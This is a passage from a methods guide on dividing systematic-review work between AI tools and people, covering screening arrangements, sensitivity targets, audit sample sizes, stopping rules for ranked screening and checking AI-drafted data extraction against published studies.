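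This division of tasks works better for extraction and drafting, where looking up a cited passage is faster than finding it. *Beyond evaluation*, from the review software company Covidence, describes a feature that suggests a study's sponsor and shows a supporting quotation. The reviewer must accept or reject each suggestion. On 107 studies, the feature achieved 92.2% precision and 100% recall, above the company's minimum of 80% to 85%, and Covidence released it.

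Checkers may accept a plausible draft without examining it properly, which is called automation bias. They may also overlook omissions. If a draft correctly lists three adverse events but leaves out a fourth, comparing the three with the paper will not reveal the missing one. The checker also has to look through the paper's safety results.

#### AI sorts and people take the uncertain cases

The team first defines "uncertain", for example as low confidence or disagreement between models. The AI then screens all 5,000 abstracts, and its decisions stand except on the uncertain ones, which people screen. If 20% are uncertain, one person makes 1,000 decisions and nobody reads the other 4,000 abstracts. If two people screen each uncertain abstract and disagree on 10% of them, adjudication brings the total to 2,100 decisions.

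Dividing screening between AI and experts suits large searches with clear criteria and many obviously irrelevant records, once the team has validated the tool. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models* proposes that three models screen every abstract, with their unanimous decisions accepted and people deciding the rest. The study is a proof of concept, so its results may not hold for other topics.

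The AI's confident mistakes are the weak point in dividing review tasks between AI and experts. *Multi AI model triage in literature reviews* (2026) tested whether a small model could catch studies that a more capable one had missed. Where the two models made different mistakes, cross-checking recovered 60% to 75% of the missed studies, and in a review of chronic liver disease it raised recall from 96.3% to 98.9%. Cross-checking recovered only 5% to 26% where the small model usually repeated the other's false exclusions. A team cannot tell from the number of disagreements alone whether its models tend to make the same mistakes.

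Ranking abstracts has a similar problem. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and the screening program ASReview rank abstracts from Cochrane reviews. Both gave low ranks to some studies that the reviews had included, and the researchers concluded that people still had to review every abstract. Ranking is safe if people eventually read the whole list, but they may miss relevant studies if they stop early.

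#### AI decides and people audit a sample

The AI decides whether to keep or exclude each abstract, and a person checks a random 10%, or 500, of those decisions. Most of the checks should be on exclusions, because the team will catch most wrongly kept records when it reads the full texts. The team also needs to decide in advance what result would make it change the AI's instructions or return to human screening.

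An audit can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the AI excludes 4,500 abstracts, nine of them wrongly. A random check of 450 has about a 39% chance of finding none of the nine (0.9⁹). If it finds any, it will probably find only one, leaving the other eight wrongly excluded.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a software-engineering review, shows how to report this uncertainty. It found one error in 207 audited exclusions and projected about nine missed records among the 1,860 unaudited ones, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 50. It estimated that the nine would yield about four more included studies, too few to change most of its findings. Missing that many studies could change the findings of a drug review in which only two trials report long-term results.

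Auditors can also sample more heavily where they expect errors. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a check of 150 records that a model had rejected. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant, but the auditors flagged nine of the 60 medium-confidence ones. Further screening added 12 papers to the review. A simple random sample of the same size might have included too few medium-confidence records to show the problem.

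This arrangement suits narrow tasks on which the tool has performed consistently across many reviews. Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials is a good example. Covidence reports that an independent evaluation found the classifier's recall to be above 99%, and offers it only for medical and healthcare reviews.

Covidence withheld another feature, which used a language model to exclude abstracts according to each review's own criteria. In a trial with users, average recall was 98%, but it fell to 66% in some reviews, and the company could not predict which ones. Requiring people to check every exclusion would have removed the estimated 18% reduction in screening work. The company reported these figures itself, but they are unfavorable to a product it wanted to sell. Because recall can vary this much between reviews, a high average elsewhere cannot replace a test within the review.

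### Counting the work, including validation

The totals of 1,000 and 500 decisions leave out the decisions needed to show that the tool is good enough. If two people first screen 500 of the 5,000 abstracts independently and a third settles 50 disagreements, this pilot takes 1,050 decisions and leaves 4,500 abstracts for the AI. The last two arrangements therefore save less work than their totals suggest.

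| Arrangement | Human decisions without a pilot | With a pilot | Hours at one minute per decision | Abstracts no person reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people, no AI | 10,500 | Not needed | 175 | 0 |
| AI as second reviewer | 5,500 | Not needed | 92 | 0 |
| AI drafts, a person checks everything | 5,000 | Not needed | 83 | 0 |
| AI sorts, one person takes uncertain cases | 1,000 | 1,950 | 33 | 3,600 |
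| AI decides, a person audits 10% | 500 | 1,500 | 25 | 4,050 |

The hours for the last two rows include the pilot. The other arrangements don't need a pilot because a person judges every abstract, which lets the team measure the AI's performance as it works.

Most of the time saved comes from no longer having a person read every abstract. Letting AI decide on the abstracts instead of only sorting them saves just another 7.5 hours and leaves most of the uncertain ones unread, so sorting is the better choice unless time is extremely short.

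If the criteria are vague and 40% of abstracts are uncertain, sorting takes 2,850 decisions instead of 1,950. The pilot may also be too small. If 2% of the abstracts are relevant, it will contain only about ten relevant ones. Even if the AI finds all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 72% to 100%. A larger pilot, or one that includes known relevant studies, takes more work but may be necessary before anyone leaves 3,600 abstracts unread.

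### Matching the arrangement to the review

Covidence's decision matrix sets the required AI performance based first on the worst result of an error, then on whether a reviewer makes each decision or only audits the machine's. The requirement rises as the harm grows or the human role shrinks. Covidence rates an incorrect study sponsor as moderate harm but a wrongly excluded study as catastrophic, so it required 98% recall for automatic exclusion.

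Harm also depends on whether anyone is likely to notice the error later. A reader can trace a wrong number in the extraction table if the table gives the page number. A wrongly excluded abstract is harder to notice because it is one among thousands and nothing later in the review draws attention to it.

Urgency can justify accepting more risk, but it does not make an error less harmful. These examples show how the three considerations combine.

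| Task | Urgency | Harm from an error | Would an error show later? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping research for a meeting next week | High | Low, if nobody treats the map as complete | Partly, in a later full review | AI decides, people audit a sample |
| Screening for a frequently updated policy review | High | High | Seldom | AI sorts after validation; otherwise AI as second reviewer |
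| Screening for a guideline on a drug's harms | Moderate | High | Seldom | AI as second reviewer |
| Extracting results for a meta-analysis | Any | High | Yes, with page references | AI drafts, a person checks every number |

For the first task, *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* makes the researchers responsible for keeping the map to its intended purpose. The second task resembles a training case from Flemyng and Lenkewitz, a living review on climate and health that will inform national policy. They would let AI make the screening decisions if its performance is acceptable, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, the AI would only make suggestions and the review authors would decide.

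Guidance for Cochrane's own rapid reviews is less flexible. Gartlehner and colleagues tell authors not to automate any step fully and require a person to verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions. This rules out the two least labor-intensive arrangements for some of the reviews that most need speed. The rule dates from November 2025 and may prove too strict for a tool that passes a demanding test within the review. Until it changes, a Cochrane rapid review team with one screener should use AI as the second reviewer.

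For guideline reviews in general, ARISMA also allows AI as a prefilter, but AI cannot exclude records alone unless the team has validation evidence from the same field and explicitly justifies the choice. A team that meets this condition could begin with AI as second reviewer and use the first thousand or so decisions as its validation sample. If the AI performs well enough, the team can amend the protocol and use AI to sort the remaining abstracts. If not, the team can continue with AI as second reviewer, since a person has already screened every abstract so far.

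## Screening studies: how many misses to allow and how to check

When AI excludes an abstract that nobody reads, the review can lose a relevant study without anyone noticing. The team therefore has to decide in advance what share of relevant studies it will accept missing, and then show that the actual share is no larger. A small check is weak evidence of this, because a reviewer can read 300 of a tool's exclusions and find no mistakes even when the tool has missed nearly half of the relevant studies.

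### When a missed study changes the result

A false inclusion only adds reading time. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to reject each full text, 200 extra irrelevant ones take about 33 hours. A false exclusion can change the review's findings, so *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* recommends accepting low precision to keep sensitivity high.

The effect of missing a study depends on its weight in the meta-analysis and on how much its result differs from the others. Suppose five trials measure how many heart attacks a drug prevents. Four small trials each find 2 fewer per 100 patients, with a standard error of 1. The fifth, larger trial finds no difference, with a standard error of 0.5. If τ² is zero, each small trial has a weight of 1 and the large one 4.

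| Trials in the analysis | Recall | Heart attacks prevented per 100 patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---|
| All five | 100% | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| One small trial missing | 80% | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.6) |
| Large trial missing | 80% | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) |

Recall is the same in the last two rows, but losing the large trial doubles the apparent benefit.

Misses unrelated to the results mainly reduce precision. *The art and science of study identification* notes that even a few missing studies can leave a meta-analysis without the power to detect a real effect. Misses that depend on the results are worse because they bias the estimate. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* examines one way this could happen. If authors leave an unremarkable result out of the abstract, anyone who selects studies by abstract is more likely to miss the study, and the remaining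 studies may exaggerate the effect.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, measured how missing studies affect conclusions, using 135 outcomes from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests. They checked whether each test's pooled accuracy stayed on the same side of a fixed threshold when screening ended early. With about 75% of the relevant studies, the answer differed from that of the full evidence for 4% of outcomes when they judged false positives, and for 11% when they judged sensitivity. Every outcome had at least five studies, so these results are a poor guide to questions that rest on two or three trials.

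Other comparisons differ on whether missed studies affect a review's findings. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* examined six German screening projects in which single screeners had missed studies. In four, the reviewers would have found the studies anyway through reference lists or trial registries, and in the other two the conclusions would not have changed. But in *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews*, removing the studies that a narrow search had missed changed two of the four main meta-analyses. One of those fell from ten studies to three.

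The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, an automated system that its developers used to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people checked the discrepancies, the new meta-analyses produced results that became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Some of the extra studies may have been newer than the original reviews, so these changes don't show that studies missed by human reviewers had distorted all three results.

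### How many studies people miss

Flemyng and colleagues cite a 13% risk that a lone screener will wrongly exclude a relevant study. This figure comes from a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). The researchers took 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, one on a drug topic and one on public health. They trained 280 participants on the Cochrane Crowd website and randomly assigned them abstracts to screen. They then compared the participants' 24,942 decisions, about 12 per abstract, with the published reviews.

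| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 86.6% (80.6% to 91.2%) | 79.2% (77.4% to 80.9%) |
| Two screeners | 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) | 68.7% (66.4% to 71.0%) |

The 13% applies to each relevant study, so a lone screener would miss two or three on average in a review with 20 relevant studies. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 94%.

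A single screener missed 13.4% of relevant studies, and two screeners together missed 2.5%. If their misses had been independent, two screeners would have missed 1.8% (13.4% × 13.4%), so the participants missed the same studies only a little more often than chance would predict.

The trial covered only two topics, and its participants were not working on their own reviews. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* had earlier found only four usable evaluations, covering nine reviewers. Experience may not help much. In the German projects, screeners who had done more than ten previous screenings wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as those with average experience, after adjusting for group size. The researchers did not investigate why.

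A team can compare its target with these figures. Cochrane's semaglutide review had only two trials with results beyond 24 months. A screener with 86.6% sensitivity has a 25% chance of missing at least one of them. At 95% sensitivity the chance is 10%, and at 97.5% it is 5%. A target of 95% is reasonable for a broad review with dozens of studies, but it is too low to rely on alone when a question depends on two or three trials. For such a question, the team should keep a human screener alongside the AI and also check reference lists and registries. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* could not establish which recovery method works best, because the only evidence was one case study.

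The target for trusting a tool's exclusions should also be stricter than the threshold for abandoning an experiment. For example, slides published by the National Academies describe abandoning an experiment if sensitivity falls below 80%.

### Recent tests of language models

Otto-SR's developers tested its screening on five reviews. *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians, reports that the system screens with GPT-4.1 and that its team, from the University of Toronto, Harvard, MIT and the payments company Stripe, had not released it publicly as of 2026.

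In *Assessment of Autonomous Literature Review Systems for Umbrella Review Screening*, Kallmes, Young and colleagues tested a Nested Knowledge feature that turns eligibility criteria into yes-or-no questions. Kallmes is Nested Knowledge's chief executive. The test used an umbrella review (a review of systematic reviews) on the safety of a class of stomach-acid drugs.

Two further tests used general-purpose models from other companies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts with open models on four reviews. The published abstracts on otto-SR and the Nested Knowledge feature name no funder, so the table shows who ran each test.

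| System | Reviews tested | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity or work saved | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| otto-SR | 5 reviews, 32,357 records | Original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | 96.7% | 97.9% specificity | Its developers |
| Nested Knowledge | 1 review, 775 records | Published review's decisions | 97.7% | 86% specificity, calculated from the counts | Team led by the company's chief executive |
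| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 reviews, 11,389 records | Human reviewers' decisions | 90% to 100% | 65% to 97% less work | Users of the model |
| Llama 3.1 | Same 5 reviews | Same | 90% to 100% | 62% to 97% less work | Users of the model |
| Qwen 2.5 | Same 5 reviews | Same | 77% to 89% | 76% to 99% less work | Users of the model |
| Llama and Mistral models | 4 reviews | Published reviews' decisions | 83.6% on average | 36.6% specificity on average | Users of the models |

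The last row averages good and bad prompts, so a careful team should do better. But the prompts that best balanced finding relevant records with excluding irrelevant ones reached only 72.2% sensitivity and 66.1% specificity. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) also found large differences between models on two non-Cochrane reviews. In the larger one, with 71 included studies among 7,741 abstracts, most models excluded irrelevant records well but had trouble finding relevant ones, and the prompt's wording affected how many they found.

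#### Whether AI screens better than people

In a 2026 conference abstract on otto-SR, Cao, who leads the project, describes its performance as "superhuman". Otto-SR reached 96.7% sensitivity, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers working in pairs. In the 2020 trial, however, pairs reached 97.5%. The reviews and screeners differed, so these figures can't be used to rank otto-SR against the pairs in the 2020 trial. Still, the size of its lead depends heavily on the people chosen for comparison.

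*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports a similar gap. On 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews, the best sensitivity among human researchers was 77.5%, while the best model and prompt reached 100%. The study team chose its prompts using the same records, which favours the models, before validating the best combinations on 119,695 records from repeated searches.

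These comparisons use lists of included studies as reference standards, so gaps in the lists also distort the results. The AI isn't penalized for missing a study that the earlier reviewers also missed, and when it finds an eligible study that they missed, that counts as a false inclusion. The 50 extra studies in otto-SR's Cochrane test suggest that such lists can be far from complete, at least once a review is due for an update.

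#### Why published scores may be too high

Developers can avoid tuning their prompts to the test answers by locking the test records before they start. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, examined 229 studies with 440 separate tests of language models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report locking the test set before optimising their prompts, though some may have done so. Cao is a co-author of this critique.

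A published review may also be in a model's training data. The team that tried 515 prompts avoided this by choosing reviews published after the models' training ended. Its models scored low, but they were also weaker, so the low scores don't prove that leaked answers helped models in other tests.

*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, however, points out that most published studies tested models that are now outdated. Current models may screen considerably better, but a team can't infer their sensitivity from older results. Formal validation is also uncommon. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, counted 17 validation studies among 2,476 publications retrieved in a search on AI in health economics and outcomes research.

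### How many relevant records a test needs

If a tool's true sensitivity is exactly 95%, the chance that it keeps all n relevant records is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 records and 4.8% for 59. If the tool misses none of 59 relevant records, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. One miss raises the number of relevant records needed to 93, and two raise it to 124.

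The same calculation works for other targets. The last column assumes that 2% of the abstracts are relevant and that the team finds its test records by screening at random.

| Sensitivity to show | Relevant records needed with no misses | With one miss | Abstracts to screen for a test with no misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 86.6%, as for one screener in the 2020 trial | 21 | 34 | 1,050 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 2,950 |
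| 97.5%, as for two screeners in the 2020 trial | 119 | 188 | 5,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |

Many published tests are too small to support the claims that readers might draw from them. In Kallmes and colleagues' test, the tool kept 42 of 43 included reviews (97.7%, 95% confidence interval 88% to 99.6%). Only one of the five reviews in the three-model comparison had more than 59 eligible studies, so even perfect recall on any of the other four could not establish 95% sensitivity for that topic. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on titles and abstracts from 165 articles. Even if a third of those articles (55) had been relevant, that would have been too few to establish 95% sensitivity.

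Combining reviews gives a larger sample of relevant records. In the 2024 preprint *Loon Lens 1.0 Validation*, Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues repeated eight drug reviews by Canada's Drug Agency. Their tool missed three of 287 relevant records, few enough to rule out an average sensitivity below 95% on this material. But the researchers chose the reviews for convenience and made the reference decisions themselves. An average over eight reviews can also hide poor performance on one of them.

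The 59 records must be a fair sample of those the tool will screen. Studies that the tool found can't test it, because it has already kept them. A team can save time by using the included studies from an older review of the same question, as long as newer studies describe their patients and treatments in much the same way. The team should set the sample size and the permitted number of misses before seeing any results, because adding records until a tool passes invalidates the stated confidence level.

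A demanding test also rejects good tools. A tool with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of keeping all 59 records. A team that expects occasional misses should plan for 93 or 124 relevant records from the start.

### Auditing the exclusions

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records. The AI keeps 1,000, of which 100 prove relevant, and excludes 9,000. A reviewer reads a random sample of 300 excluded records and finds none relevant.

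If a share q of the exclusions is relevant, the chance that 300 sampled exclusions are all irrelevant is about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 0.99%. At that share, the AI could have missed up to about 89 relevant studies among the 9,000 exclusions, and its sensitivity could be as low as 100/189, or 53%.

Reviewers have to compare the number of missed studies with the 100 found, not with the 9,000 excluded, because even an error rate below 1% among 9,000 exclusions can mean many missed studies relative to 100.

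To rule out a sensitivity below 95%, the team has to show that the AI missed no more than five studies, since 100/105 is 95.2% and 100/106 is 94.3%. That takes a much larger sample. The table accounts for the sample coming from a limited pile, which lowers the first figure from 89 to 87.

| Exclusions read, none relevant | Most studies the AI could have missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
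|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 87 | 53% | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 25 | 80% | 8 hours |
| 2,000 | 11 | 90% | 17 hours |
| 3,540 | 5 | 95% | 30 hours |

Reading about 3,500 exclusions takes 39% of the time needed to read them all, but it is still less work than a random pilot here. If about 1% of the 10,000 records are relevant, the team would have to screen about 5,900 in the pilot to find 59 relevant ones.

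If the reviewer finds one relevant record among the first 300, the best estimate is that the AI missed 30, and the true number could be around 140. The team should then find out why the AI excluded that record, revise the instructions and screen again, because correcting only that record would leave the likely cause in place.

A small audit can still catch a tool that fails badly. If the AI had missed 300 relevant studies among the 9,000, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But finding none in the sample doesn't justify a claim of 95% sensitivity.

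### When to stop reading a ranked list

Many screening programs rank abstracts instead of excluding them. Reviewers screen the first batch, and the program learns from their decisions and moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Relevant abstracts become rarer as the reviewers continue. Reviewers save work only if they stop before the end of the list, but at that point they don't know how many relevant abstracts remain.

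#### Why a run of irrelevant records is a poor signal

A common rule is to stop screening after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, often 50. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a random run of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. With 5,000 records unread, the team would then miss about 100 relevant ones. The rule doesn't account for the number of unread records or how many relevant studies the team has already found.

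Another stopping rule estimates the total number of relevant records from a random sample at the start. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) shows how unreliable this is, using 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant. With a starting sample of 1,000, the estimate is too low in 48% of cases, so the team stops before reaching 95% recall. In another 29%, the estimate is so high that the team reads every record, looking for relevant studies that don't exist.

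#### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a test based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of drawing a given number of relevant records from a finite set without putting any back. Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant records in a ranked list and 5,000 records remain unread.

1. The team sets a target recall of 95% and a confidence level of 95%.
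2. It works out the smallest number of unread relevant records that would put recall below the target. With ten left, recall is 190/200, exactly 95%. With 11 left, it is 190/201, or 94.5%. The critical number is therefore 11.
3. Reviewers stop following the ranking and read a random sample of the unread records. They read 1,200 and find none relevant.
4. The team calculates how likely this result would be if 11 relevant records had been in the pile. Each had roughly a 76% chance of staying outside the sample, so the probability is about 0.76¹¹, or 4.9%.
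5. Because 4.9% is below 5%, the team rejects the possibility that recall is under 95%, and stops. Otherwise it reads more records and repeats the calculation.

In general, let F be the number of relevant records found before sampling, k the number found in the sample, T the target recall, N the number of records unread when sampling began and n the sample size. The critical number K is

K = (F + k)/T − F + 1, rounded down

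and the probability to compare with 5% is

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from 0 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the sample of 1,200 had contained one relevant record, K would be 12 and p about 18%. The reviewers would have to continue to about 1,700 records without finding another.

Another version of the test needs no separate random sample because it treats the most recently screened part of the ranked list as if it were random. This is conservative as long as those records are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran each rule 100 times on 21 sets of records, with a target of 95% recall.

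| Stopping rule | Work saved | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% on average | 39% |
| Total estimated from a starting sample | Most often 0% | 40% |
| Hypergeometric test, random sample | 15% on average | 3.3% |
| Hypergeometric test, ranked records | 17% on average | 0.95% |

The reliable rules save much less work, especially when relevant studies are rare. In one set of 5,999 records, reviewers had found 45 of the 47 relevant ones with 5,029 still unread. To stop, they had to rule out three more relevant records among the unread ones, which would take a random sample of about 3,180 with no relevant records in it. In a review of proton-beam therapy with 240 relevant records, they had to rule out 13 among 3,369 unread records, for which a sample of about 690 would be enough. The test therefore suits broad topics with many relevant studies.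 In theory, repeating the test after every record makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, but the simulations suggest that the effect is small in practice.

#### Rules with less certain guarantees

Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, offer a practical heuristic for deciding when to stop ranked screening. Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues (2026), in *To include or not to include*, simulated it on four large sets of records about managing medicines. With the recommended settings, it found every included study in three sets and saved about 90% of the work. In the fourth, where only 0.08% of 16,218 records were eligible, it found 87% of the included studies. A simpler model with different settings found them all, but a team starting a new review would not know beforehand which settings it needed.

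Fletcher and Stevenson's approach does not use recall as the target. One of their rules stops screening when the confidence interval for the pooled result lies entirely on one side of a decision threshold. It saved 74% to 85% of the reading and led to the same decision as the full evidence for 93% to 97% of outcomes, although it had found fewer than half of the relevant studies. The rule could be useful for quickly judging whether a test is accurate enough. It is a poor basis for a guideline, which also needs evidence on rare harms and patient subgroups that may be in the unread studies.

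#### Reporting the decision to stop

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for a stopping rule. The rule should aim for a stated recall, give a reliable level of confidence that the team has reached it, and need no settings that depend on knowing the answers in advance. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records meets none of these requirements. In the worst 5% of the 2020 simulations, stopping after 50 consecutive irrelevant records left recall at 53% or lower.

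They also note that version 6.4 of the Cochrane Handbook, current when they wrote, did not recommend stopping early. A Cochrane team should therefore agree any stopping rule with its editors at the protocol stage. The finished review could report the example above like this:

> Ranked screening found 190 relevant records. We then read a random 1,200 of the 5,000 unread records and found none relevant. We reject the hypothesis that recall was below 95% (p = 0.049).

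This statement assumes that the readers recognised every relevant record they saw. If one person did all the screening with the 86.6% sensitivity measured in 2020, 95% recall means 95% of what that person would have kept, or about 82% of the relevant studies. Likewise, if one reader with that sensitivity audits 300 exclusions and finds nothing, the AI could have missed about 103 studies instead of 89. Two people should therefore read the audit or stopping sample independently, even if one person did all the earlier screening.

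## Extracting data and judging bias: how to check an AI draft

Extraction errors are easier to catch than missed studies, but people still make many of them. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites research in which up to half of the studies in systematic reviews had at least one extraction error. *EviSearch* (2026) cites an audit in which researchers could not reproduce the data for 17% of trials. The fair comparison for a checked AI draft is therefore a human-made table with the usual errors.

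### Checking each item against its source

In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for the American Dental Association's guidelines. It attaches a word-for-word quotation and page reference to every value. A team using this kind of tool could work as follows.

1. Define each item, with a rule for the likely confusions, such as "the number analysed, not the number enrolled".
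2. Run the tool on three to five papers, compare the results with the papers and rewrite the definitions that failed.
3. Run it on the remaining papers, asking for a value, a quotation and a page each time.
4. Open the paper at that page. Check the value, then the treatment arm, outcome, time point, unit and type of statistic.
5. Search the paper for anything the draft omits or marks "not reported".
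6. Record the AI's value, the final value and the reason for any change.

The fourth step takes the most care, because a correctly quoted number can still be in the wrong column, as in the earlier gallbladder example. Large tables are the usual source of errors. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a language model extracting the results of a cancer trial in one pass. Of 12 subgroup rows, eight contained at least one error and two were missing. The same model extracted the whole table correctly when it worked in stages and reread the paper to correct its first answers.

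### How this compares with two independent extractors

Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, and strongly prefers it for study characteristics. Each person fills in the form from the paper, and the team resolves the differences. Gartlehner's slides collect error rates from earlier research on human extraction:

| Method | Errors |
|---|---:|
| One person | 34% to 36% |
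| One person extracts, another checks | 16% to 24% |
| Two people extract independently | 14% to 16% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second person. Independent extraction also helps reveal omissions, because the two tables differ if only one person records an adverse event.

A team can keep that advantage by using the AI as one of the two extractors, as long as the human extractor finishes before seeing the AI's answers. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* tested a model for this role and found 92.4% of its answers correct or satisfactory and 5.2% completely false. In EviStreams, the two reviewers cannot see each other's entries, but both see the AI's, so they are not fully independent. If both accept the same wrong value, the software records an agreement.

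### The 2025 study within reviews

The best evidence on AI drafts with human checking comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025). The comparison covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items in six ongoing reviews. The reviews' topics included hospital-acquired infections, bereavement care and nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery.

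Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the design. Each review team defined the items it needed. In the human-only arm, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted arm, a separate team wrote the prompts, Claude extracted the data, and one person checked them. Adjudicators who did not know which arm had produced which table then compared the two, and consulted the source paper wherever the tables differed. One adjudicator graded each error and identified who had made it, a second reviewed those decisions, and a third settled any disagreements.

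| | AI draft, one person checks | One person extracts, another checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4% to 91.6%) | 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of extracted data that is correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors (95% confidence interval) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
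| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted arm was slightly more accurate and had about the same rate of major errors. It was also 41 minutes faster per study, but the difference varied widely between reviews. With AI assistance, the median time fell from 113 minutes to 45 in the tobacco prevention review but rose from 60 to 85 in the nerve-block review.

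The two arms' data matched on only 77.2% of items. Since 9% of items were wrong in one arm and 11% in the other, errors can explain at most 20 points of the 22.8% that differed, so on at least 2.8% of items, or about 260, the arms differed although neither was wrong. A clearer definition would have prevented the mismatch in Gartlehner's example, where one team extracted the results for everyone as originally assigned and the other extracted the results for those who had followed the protocol.

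The study's main limitation is that its human-only arm used extraction plus a check, so it can't show that a checked AI draft is as good as the two independent extractors Cochrane requires for outcome data. The adjudicators also went back to the papers only where the arms differed, so an identical mistake in both would have counted as correct. Grading the errors took subjective judgement, and the teams found it hard to track their time consistently. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The one for major errors matches a formula that treats all 9,341 items as independent, but a confusing paper tends to produce several errors.

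The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, a research institute where Gartlehner works, funded the study. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a language model "can improve accuracy". The published version says only that AI assistance may offer a viable and more efficient alternative, which better fits the nearly equal rates of major errors.

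### Newer models

The 2025 study used Claude versions 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Kosuri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from published reviews, without any human correction. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision, ranged from 0.74 for a set of oral cancer studies to 0.90 for a set of antibiotic trials. The three models scored within about 0.05 of each other on every set. The instructions could matter far more than the choice of model. Removing the hints, rules and examples cut Claude's score from 0.72 to 0.25 on one oral cancer form, though the average loss across all forms was only 0.05.

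They then examined 1,003 discrepancies between the models' answers and the reference standard, mostly in papers chosen because the models had scored poorly on them. About 68% came from errors in the reference data, ambiguous definitions, differing conventions or the scoring itself. Another 30% were model errors. The model had left something out in 138 of these and had used the wrong arm, time point, patient group or denominator in 160. A methodologist checked every classification, but the developers were judging their own system.

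A randomised trial offers weaker support for AI-assisted extraction than its design suggests. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers completed 20 tasks on mpox papers, with or without summaries by OpenAI's o3. Tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summaries and 34.5 without. The adjusted time saving was 7.9 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but a single specialist marked the answers. The reviewers were also summarising papers, not copying results for a meta-analysis.

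*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 92.0% extraction accuracy and a fall in processing time from about 116 hours to 10 across screening, extraction and bias assessment. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining errors would matter. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications and found that those on language models tended to report results such as recall less well. Low recall would indicate omissions, the most common error in both arms of the 2025 study.

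### Major, moderate and inconsequential errors

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* defines three grades of error. The 2025 study used nearly the same scheme but called the middle grade "minor". The examples here are invented.
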